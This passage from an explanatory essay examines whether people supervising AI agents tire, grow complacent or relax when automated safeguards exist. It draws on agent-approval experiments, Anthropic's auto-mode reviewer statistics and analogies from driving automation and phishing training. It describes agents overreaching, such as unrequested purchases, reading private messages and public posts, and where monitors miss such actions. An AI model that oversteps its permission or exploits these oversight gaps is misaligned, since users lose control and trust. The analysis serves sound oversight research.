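The group with ten prompts did slightly worse than the group with 18, though the difference could easily be chance. If too many prompts had been the problem, the group with ten should have done better. Knowing that a model had screened the actions may also have reassured its members. The group that set its own rules approved the most overreach, but its figures are harder to compare because people saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

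Participants also weren't simply clicking through. Those asked about every action approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, probably because they thought it was helpful, but approved a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Excluding the call, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions. The session took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment shows how people review when they are fresh rather than tired.

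Other recent experiments also gave each participant only a few decisions or tasks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 12 approval decisions each. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative websites, each participant oversaw an agent on eight tasks. A developer may answer that many prompts in a morning. Evidence that people approve agents' actions less carefully after hundreds of requests still comes mostly from user reports and research on other tasks.

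### What a 93% approval rate can show

When Anthropic introduced automated review, it wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. This is the figure people most often cite as evidence of approval fatigue. In the same article, Anthropic stated that people stop paying close attention over time, but it did not report how many of the requests deserved approval or whether users approved more at the end of a session than at the beginning.

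Like the 97% rate discussed earlier, this figure fits both careful and careless reviewing. If 7% of requests are bad, a reviewer who refuses exactly those requests approves 93%. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random also approves 93%, but catches only about 7% of the bad ones.

A 93% approval rate limits the share of bad requests a reviewer can catch if bad requests are common. If 14% of requests were bad, even a reviewer who never refused a good one could catch only half of the bad ones. If 1% were bad, the reviewer could have caught anywhere from none to all of them. Bad requests probably make up well below 7% of requests in ordinary coding, so most refusals would have other reasons. The user may have changed their mind or want the agent to try a different method.

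People also disagree about which requests are bad. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. If each had approved exactly the actions it labeled safe, their approval rates would have been 70% and 36%, even if they were equally attentive. The reviewers were simulated and the cases were deliberately difficult, but human teams are likely to differ in the same way.

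The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported later in 2026, up from 93%, does not show that users had grown more tired. Perfect reviewers would have produced the same increase if better models had reduced the share of bad requests from 7% to 3%. To show fatigue, a study would need to find that people catch a smaller share of comparable harmful requests late in a session than early in it.

### How asking more often can catch less

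If people do tire, then beyond some point, showing them more requests makes them catch fewer harmful ones. In an invented example, a developer receives 100 requests in a day, including five harmful ones that arrive at random times. The developer catches 90% of harmful requests among the first 20. After that, the catch rate falls by one percentage point with each request until it levels off at 20%.

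The average over the day is the sum of the catch rates for all 100 positions, divided by 100. The first 20 requests contribute 18, the next 70 contribute 38.15, and the last ten contribute 2:

(18 + 38.15 + 2) / 100 = 58%

The developer therefore catches about 2.9 of the five harmful requests. Now suppose that a filter approves 80 requests automatically and shows the developer the other 20, including four of the harmful ones. The developer is fresh for all of them and catches

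4 × 0.90 = 3.6

The filter lets one harmful request through without the developer seeing it, but the developer catches enough of the others to outweigh that miss. The filter is a net benefit whenever it passes at least 65% of the harmful requests to the developer, because 0.65 × 0.90 is about 58%.

A less selective filter has to be more accurate, because the developer is more tired by the end:

| Requests shown | Average catch rate for those shown | Share of harmful requests the filter must pass on to match showing all 100 |
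|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 65% |
| 40 | 85% | 69% |
| 60 | 76% | 76% |
| 80 | 67% | 87% |
| 100 | 58% | 100% |

A short list is not necessarily the best choice, because a filter that shows 40 requests will usually include more of the harmful ones than a filter that shows 20. If the 40-request filter showed the developer all five harmful requests, the developer would catch 4.2 of them on average.

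The result also depends on how much the developer tires. If the catch rate never fell below 60%, showing all 100 requests would catch 3.5 harmful ones, and a filter that showed only 20 would have to include 78% of the harmful requests to catch as many. If the developer did not tire at all, hiding requests could only reduce the number caught. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so under the assumptions used here they would not yet have begun to tire. That may be why fewer prompts did not help them.

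Removing prompts without regard to danger is much worse than either choice. If the 80 automatic approvals were chosen at random, the developer would on average see only one of the five harmful requests and catch 0.9. Users can cause the same problem with a rule that always allows a certain kind of command. Many Claude Code users, for example, had rules allowing all Python scripts. Anthropic's automated review suspends such rules because they would otherwise let the commands most capable of doing damage skip review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that every method of reducing fatigue in the commercial products it surveyed either lets the agent do more without permission or relies on a correctly configured sandbox.

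A good filter may also help by making harmful requests more common among those the developer sees. In the example, they make up 5% of everything the agent asks but 20% of what the developer sees, so the prevalence effect should weaken. A safeguard that blocks harmful requests itself does the opposite, since it makes them rarer among the requests that reach the developer.

Turan obtained a similar pattern in a simulation with the same 125 actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. Each further request lowers its reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the share of actions the system referred to this reviewer.

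| Requests the reviewer can handle before tiring | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy sent most actions to the reviewer, but never all of them. It sent so many partly because Turan had labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing either approval or a block, a far higher share than in an ordinary day's work.

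As Turan acknowledges, the simulation produces this pattern because it assumes that reviewers tire, so it is not evidence that people do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Yan's fresh participants approved two in five cases of overreach. Turan proposes measuring how real reviewers' performance declines and knew of no study that had done so for agents' actions. Without that measurement, a company can know that developers can be prompted too often, but not whether the limit for its own developers is 20 prompts a day or 200.

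## Do people check less when another safeguard exists?

A filter that screens an agent's requests saves the supervisor effort. It may also make the supervisor feel safer and look less closely at whatever the filter lets through. This second effect would be risk compensation in the strict sense. Researchers have looked for it among parents, guards, factory inspectors and office workers, and recently among people who supervise agents. The harm it does depends largely on whether the safeguard still works when the person is careless.

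### Childproof caps and the lulling effect

In 1972, US regulators began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist Kip Viscusi found no downward shift in poisoning rates for the products with safety caps, and a higher level of poisonings from related products without them. Poisonings from the capped products should have fallen if parents had stored the bottles as carefully as before. Viscusi called this pattern a "lulling effect", in which people who feel protected by a technical safeguard take fewer precautions, even against dangers it does not cover.

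Parents could undermine the caps in two ways. Some left them off, perhaps because they were hard to open, just as a developer might switch off a sandbox because it blocks downloads. Others may have left closed bottles within a child's reach because they believed the caps were childproof. Only the second group was compensating for the protection. An easier cap would help the first group but could make the second even less careful.

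The rise in poisonings from uncapped products is the most worrying part of the finding because it suggests that feeling protected against one risk made parents less careful about another, a pattern also seen in Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment. However, Viscusi concedes that he cannot use the data to separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. For example, if families switched from aspirin to other painkillers, more children would have found those painkillers even if parents were just as careful as before.

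Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the packaging had saved about 700 children's lives since the early 1970s, after accounting for the general fall in accidental child deaths and changes in how much medicine people used. The commission enforces the packaging rules, so it was judging its own work, but outside researchers largely agree that the packaging worked. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review, cites a reduction of nearly 45% in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five.

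Both sides could be right, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the commission counted deaths. The review describes a child-resistant cap as a way to delay a child until an adult intervenes, not as a complete barrier. A child who needs two minutes to open a bottle has less time to swallow the pills. The caps could therefore have prevented deaths without much changing the number of poisonings.

The review also reports that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances in child-resistant packaging. This can happen even if the packaging works, as long as most medicines come in it. Suppose 90% of medicines come in such packs and 55% of poisonings involve them. The other 10% of medicines then account for 45% of poisonings, so the risk per pack is about seven times as high without the protection.

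People who take less care because a safeguard exists may have judged its protection correctly. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, had 200 people try cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. Participants believed the new lighters were safer, but the study found no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs*, a study of household packaging, notes that adults leave child-resistant packs open by accident as well as on purpose, so an open pack is not always a sign of misplaced confidence.

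### When more guards mean less security

A cap protects a child only if an adult closes it. Organisations often try to depend less on any one person by adding a second safeguard or a second checker, which engineers call redundancy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could increase the danger. Sagan described three ways in which redundancy can backfire:

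- A common-mode error is a single fault that disables every component at once, and an extra component can introduce one. A new guard might be working for the attackers.
- Social shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation means that managers take on more dangerous work because they feel secure.

Aircraft engines illustrate the first problem. A second engine keeps a plane in the air if the first one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.001% chance of a fatal fire on any flight. The chance of losing the plane is about 1% with one engine, 0.012% with two and 0.003% with three. With four it rises to 0.004%, because the fourth engine adds more risk from fire than it removes as a spare. A second AI reviewer could cause a similar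 problem if it needed its own copy of the agent's passwords, since attackers could steal either copy.

Common-mode errors can occur even if nobody's behaviour changes, but social shirking and overcompensation are both forms of risk compensation. A developer is shirking if they read an agent's code less carefully because a colleague will read it too, and overcompensating if they respond to a new safeguard by running three agents instead of one.

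Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse happens because the model subtracts a fixed amount for each added guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness rises higher than in Sagan's model and never collapses.

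The difference is easy to calculate. If guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, n guards who are each effective with probability e stop an attack with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
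| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in all three versions. The same formula shows how much two reviewers of an agent's code can relax before the second adds nothing. If one reviewer alone would catch 75% of faults, two reviewers do equally well when each catches 50%, provided they miss faults independently. They would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit, but the company would then be paying two people for the result it could get from one.

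Bunn also argued that adding guards could make each one more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run away from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. Supervisors of AI agents may likewise make more effort if a filter leaves them few enough prompts to read closely.

Nobody knew which effect was stronger, since Bunn found no public data on how much guards shirk. A simulation can show which assumptions matter, although it cannot supply the missing data. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models officials who keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Infiltrators among the new guards made security worse. In an earlier conference version, which sets out the equations, shirking alone wasted money but did not make security worse. The simulated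 site needs 10 fully effective guards. Each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% with 12 guards and 55% with 20, so 12 guards do the work of 8.4 and 20 do the work of 11.

In this model, hiring eventually solves the problem because effectiveness never falls below 55%. Officials open more risky sites whenever they feel secure, and this, rather than overcompensation alone, leaves less margin when infiltrators appear. Similarly, a company could add a safeguard and then give its agents access to more systems, until a fault that the safeguard misses can do far more damage than before.

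### People who share a check

Psychologists have measured shirking directly, usually as social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the job, and when their own work duplicates their partner's. Someone who checks an agent's actions after a reliable automated reviewer has checked them may be in all three situations.

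Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey found social loafing among people who inspected chemical products in pairs, one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. They asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they examined. One group worked alone. The other received boards after the robot had appeared to inspect them and mark the defects, though the researchers had chosen the marks in advance.

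Each set of 80 pictures contained 24 defects. The robot marked the first three sets perfectly but missed five defects in the last set. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), while people working after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

The second group seemed to put in as much effort as the first. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent similar amounts of time on it, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants kept moving the mouse but thought less about what they saw. If so, no one could detect this kind of lapse from a log of which files a supervisor opened and how long they spent on each.

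The difference between the groups is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The comparison also uses only five defects per person.

Even if the difference is real, people and the robot together found many more defects than people alone. Participants working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, or 77. The robot marked 91, and the people working with it found 3.3 of the other five, for a total of 94.3. If they had searched as carefully as the people working alone, the total would have been 95.2, so the difference amounts to about one defect, or about 5% of the expected gain of 18. The loss is small because the robot's marks were useful however carefully people searched. A less accurate robot would have left more defects for people to find, so the same lapse would have led to more missed defects.

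Risk compensation is only one possible cause. After 240 boards without a robot error, participants may have become complacent. The prevalence effect could also explain the result, because people working alone saw defects on about a quarter of the boards, while people working with the robot had no unmarked defects to find until the last set. The red marks may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board. To isolate the effect of feeling protected, researchers could show two groups the same unmarked pictures and tell only one group that a robot had inspected the boards.

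Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and a colleague had people pack gift bags alone, with another person, or with a robot. Those working with the robot tended to report less effort but packed as many bags and made no more mistakes. *Idle Minds*, a set of experiments on teams of people and AI systems, found that AI's effect on social loafing varied.

### Phishing training and a false sense of security

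Companies often add computer security protections and keep detailed records, so computer security seems a good place to look for risk compensation. In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Karen Renaud and Merrill Warkentin (2017) explain why the stronger claim of risk homeostasis is hard to confirm there. One reason is that researchers cannot ethically leave employees exposed to real attacks to see how they behave.

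These effects are also hard to measure. A convincing study would have to record how safe people felt before and after they received a safeguard, what they did, and how much harm followed. If employees opened more suspicious attachments after getting antivirus software, that would be evidence of compensation. Evidence of homeostasis would also have to show that total harm returned to its old level, which is difficult because companies do not know how many attacks they failed to notice.

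Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies send employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one, a method known as embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) tested this method for 15 months on more than 14,000 employees of one company. Employees who received the training became more likely to fall for later phishing emails.

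The researchers suggested that the training page may have given employees a false sense that the company was protecting them, which would be a lulling effect. Employees may also have learned that clicking on a bad link leads only to a harmless web page. Perceived risk falls in both explanations, but only the first requires people to believe in a safeguard. In the same study, warnings attached to suspicious emails did help, perhaps because they told people to be careful with a particular message.

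Later studies also found little benefit from the training, but they don't clearly confirm that it does harm. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and colleagues found that embedded training helped mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that few employees read the material. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Over eight months and ten simulated phishing campaigns, trained and untrained employees fell for the emails at almost the same rate.

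Ho and colleagues found that, for some kinds of training material, employees who completed more sessions were more likely to fail later tests. This could be another lulling effect, but employees got a session only after falling for a phishing email, so those with the most sessions may have been the most easily fooled to begin with.

A false sense of security can cancel the whole benefit of training much more easily than the benefit of the robot inspector, because training, such as a lesson about phishing, only helps employees who are paying attention. The robot's marks remained useful even when its partners were inattentive.

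### What Claude Code's auto mode reviews

Auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code, can stop an action even if the user is not watching. But it does not review everything. Anthropic describes three groups of actions:

- Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so these actions run without review. So do most commands that the user has specifically allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
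- An AI reviewer examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests, uses of outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A developer who stops reading the agent's code because auto mode is on has misunderstood what auto mode protects against. For an ordinary edit inside the project, the developer's own review may be the only check. Similarly, in Viscusi's study, less careful storage did the most damage with medicines that lacked safety caps, because no cap kept children out.

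For the actions it does examine, the reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter either passes or flags each action, leaning towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real agent actions from its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
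|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces unnecessary blocks from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more than twice as much overreach. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to reduce interruptions.

The 17% figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test includes no overreach that everyone missed. If the reviewer is also more likely to miss such cases, its miss rate in ordinary use could be higher.

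Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, to prevent the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer does not see the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This protects the reviewer from misleading text but removes useful context. For example, Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had found the user's actual job, the reviewer might not have been able to tell whether it was the right one.

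Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about the user's consent, which users can judge best themselves. But auto mode does not prompt the user about an action that the reviewer classifies as safe, so the user can stop it only by watching the agent and interrupting in time.

Users also see little of what the reviewer blocks. Each refusal goes to the agent, which normally looks for a safer method. Claude Code stops and brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Someone who works for weeks without seeing a refusal may conclude that the agent never tries anything dangerous, when the reviewer has been stopping it.

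Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. It warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

These tests measure how well the reviewer performs, not whether users check edits and results less carefully once auto mode is on. The survey evidence on sandboxes and other safeguards, described earlier, is mixed. An experiment by Yan addresses the question more directly because it gave people different safeguards and recorded what they approved.

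### Standing rules in Yan's experiment

In Yan's simulated day, described earlier, 34 people decided on every action, 44 decided only on those that an AI model referred to them, and 35 set standing rules in advance. Those 35 chose whether the agent should go ahead automatically, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

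Most of the standing rules left the decision for later, so they didn't add the safeguard of a choice made calmly and in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which blocks nothing and has the person decide when the agent is about to act. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 35 people, 31 chose "ask" for at least three of the four kinds of action.

Some of this caution about absolute rules was sensible. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass that nobody had asked for, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. Both actions covered by the rule for private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any requested work. However, 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". They made these choices before seeing what the agent would do, so they could not have known that "never" would block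 only overreach.

When the agent did ask, people who had set rules were the most likely to approve overreach, and this was true of all seven actions:

| Overreaching action | Asked about every action | Asked about ten chosen by a model | Asked according to their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
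| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

In the group with rules, people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they would want in situations like those it would include. When the agent later asked to do something they had said it should never do, people with rules approved 24 of 56 requests.

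All three groups said they felt highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably, even though the group with rules blocked the least overreach.

The rules did not clearly save time either. They reduced the number of prompts, but total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, which could easily be chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, because people would not have to set the rules again.

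### Whether the rule-setters were compensating

People approved more of the agent's requests after setting up what looked like protection, which fits risk compensation. But Yan's experiment cannot identify the cause, and several explanations need separate tests.

One possible explanation for the gap is selection. People who chose "never" did not see prompts for those actions, so the approval rate leaves out some of the strictest decisions. The published counts can be used to add them back. If every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal and every action run under an "allow" rule counts as an approval, the group with rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60.4%), still 20 points above the group asked about every action. Selection can therefore account for only about 6 of the original 26 points.

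Another possible problem is that Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment ended, because that group was smaller than the others. These later recruits might have been more permissive. But the gap in how much overreach people blocked was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those originally assigned at random, though only 16 of them had set rules.

If people with rules had relaxed, they might also have answered faster. They spent an average of about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 seconds in the group that saw all 18 actions and 12 seconds in the group that saw ten. These times give no sign that people were just clicking through, but they are inconclusive because the groups answered different mixes of easy and hard prompts. Time spent is also a poor measure of attention, as it was with the circuit boards.

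The group whose prompts came from an AI model approved only slightly more overreach than the first group. Its members knew that the assistant would handle actions that fitted the request and ask about those it was unsure of. This screening may have reassured them, but a prompt was also a reason for suspicion, since overreach made up 70% of what they saw, compared with 39% for the first group. If having another safeguard had made people much less careful, the difference in approvals should have been larger.

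Setting rules may have changed how people thought about each request, even if it didn't make them feel safer. Someone who has just decided that the agent must ask before spending money may focus on whether to spend $25 on a lounge pass rather than on whether anyone asked for one. People who rejected "never" for a whole category may also feel inconsistent if they refuse an ordinary example of it.

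Participants received $10 whatever they decided, and no one could read their actual messages or spend their money. With nothing real at stake, all three groups were probably more permissive than they would be at home. The lack of stakes does not explain why the groups differed, but people with something to lose might have used their rules differently.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people "ask" rules that somebody else had chosen and telling others that an "ask" rule blocks nothing. If just being told this made people refuse more overreach, they had probably been relying on their rules for protection. If approvals fell only among people who had not chosen their own rules, choosing the rules would be the more likely cause.

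## Automation that seldom fails: evidence from drivers

The people who set rules in Yan's experiment may have relaxed because they felt protected. People can also relax without added protection, because the automation they supervise keeps working. This is called complacency, and some of the best evidence of it outside the laboratory comes from drivers. Many drivers now supervise software that steers and brakes, and researchers can film what these drivers do when they aren't watching the road.

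### How complacency develops

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

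For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

This comparison is between steady and changing performance, not good and bad automation. People may therefore stop checking because the automation has become predictable, as well as because it rarely fails.

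When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automated routine's performance varied. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later studies and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People then attend more to the manual tasks, because the automated one seems not to need them.

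Giving supervisors no other work does not solve the problem on a long watch. Mackworth's participants only had to watch a pointer, and they still missed more signals as time went on. Outside a laboratory, a bored supervisor can also find something else to do.

A driver who stops watching the lane because the car has stayed in it for a month is complacent, while one who stops because the emergency brakes would prevent a crash is compensating for risk. The first driver should become more careful after the car drifts out of the lane once, and the second after learning that the emergency brakes are off. Many cars have both lane keeping and emergency braking, so studies of ordinary driving can seldom separate the two causes.

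Some trust in reliable automation is justified, and a short calculation shows how much. If automation fails on a share q of trips, the chance of n trips without a failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ

After n trips without a failure, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the record is about 3/n. At that rate, a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. After 30 clean trips, the automation could still fail on about one trip in ten. After 1,000, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. These limits apply only to trips like the earlier ones, so a month of driving on dry motorways is little evidence of how the automation will perform in snow.

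Better automation, like an added safeguard, can still reduce harm even if the supervisor relaxes. If a new version fails a tenth as often, less harm gets through even when the supervisor catches 40% of failures instead of 80%.

### What drivers do when the car steers

Partial driving automation steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The engineering body SAE International classifies it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Examples include Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot.

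The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded research body that took part in the airbag dispute, has studied these systems with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study in which volunteers spent a month driving cars fitted with cameras. By the end of the month, the ten who drove Volvos with Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

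IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. With only ten drivers, a few people could account for much of the change. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since something that almost never happened may still be rare after a 17-fold rise.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a larger study, in which 29 people each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Two of the groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as one would expect if they had learned to trust the system.

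The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, and this changed little over the month. Its members used the newest software, and the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways. A month's experience of Pilot Assist cannot explain distraction that was already there at the start. These drivers may have begun with high expectations of the system, or they may have used the effort it saved them for something else.

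Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. They may switch on Pilot Assist because they already want to answer a message, or use it mainly in light traffic. In either case, comparing driving with and without the system would overstate how much the system itself distracts people.

IIHS also reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, then sounded escalating alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

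The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 warnings escalated beyond the first reminder. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that around the time of the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to nudge the wheel. A company that recorded only escalations would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

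Counting first reminders would also have been an unreliable measure, because in about half of the warnings the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to trigger the sensor.

Owners' own accounts are consistent with this. CBS News reported on an IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used partial automation. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that the word "Assist" suggests help for a driver, not a replacement. But the owners also differed in age and sex, and the systems differ in what they let drivers do, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of a name.

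### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Drivers who look away more might still be safer if the automation steers and brakes well enough. Crash records offer little evidence of this, though they can't rule it out.

IIHS (2024) summarised two kinds of research on Nissan and BMW cars. The first used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction, and partial automation in BMWs brought no further statistically significant reduction.

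The claims did not show whether the system was on at the time of the crash, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Suppose drivers use partial automation for 10% of their miles, and crashes are otherwise equally common per mile on all roads. If the system prevented a fifth of crashes during those miles, total crashes would fall by only 2%. If inattention instead raised crashes during those miles by a fifth, the total would rise by 2%. Analysts could easily miss either effect among thousands of claims for minor collisions.

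*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for a hidden benefit of partial automation in police reports of the kinds of crash it should prevent. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did seem safer. Their rate of rear-end crashes on motorways and similar roads was 26% lower than that of Rogues with only automatic emergency braking.

But on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system, the rate was 43% lower. If the system caused the reduction, the difference should have been larger on the roads the system was built for. Crashes in which a car left its lane showed a similar pattern, with a 25% reduction on motorways and 31% on slow roads.

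Better headlights probably explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and on motorways the reduction in lane-departure crashes reached 43% after dark. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

None of this evidence measures an offset. To measure one, researchers would need to know how many crashes the automation would prevent if drivers stayed attentive, and whether it was on when drivers crashed. The records also do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall.

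Automatic emergency braking has a much clearer record. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The braking system acts only when a crash is near, so drivers seldom notice it and, under Hedlund's visibility condition, have little reason to compensate. It also works when the driver is looking elsewhere.

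Tools for AI agents differ in a similar way. An automated reviewer that blocks a dangerous command works like an emergency brake, because it can prevent harm while the user is distracted. An agent on auto-approve is more like partial automation, because it does most of the work and leaves the user to notice its mistakes.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental software meant to drive a mapped route by itself. It was more automated than a car with Pilot Assist, but the employee in the driver's seat had much the same job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

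The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
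| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

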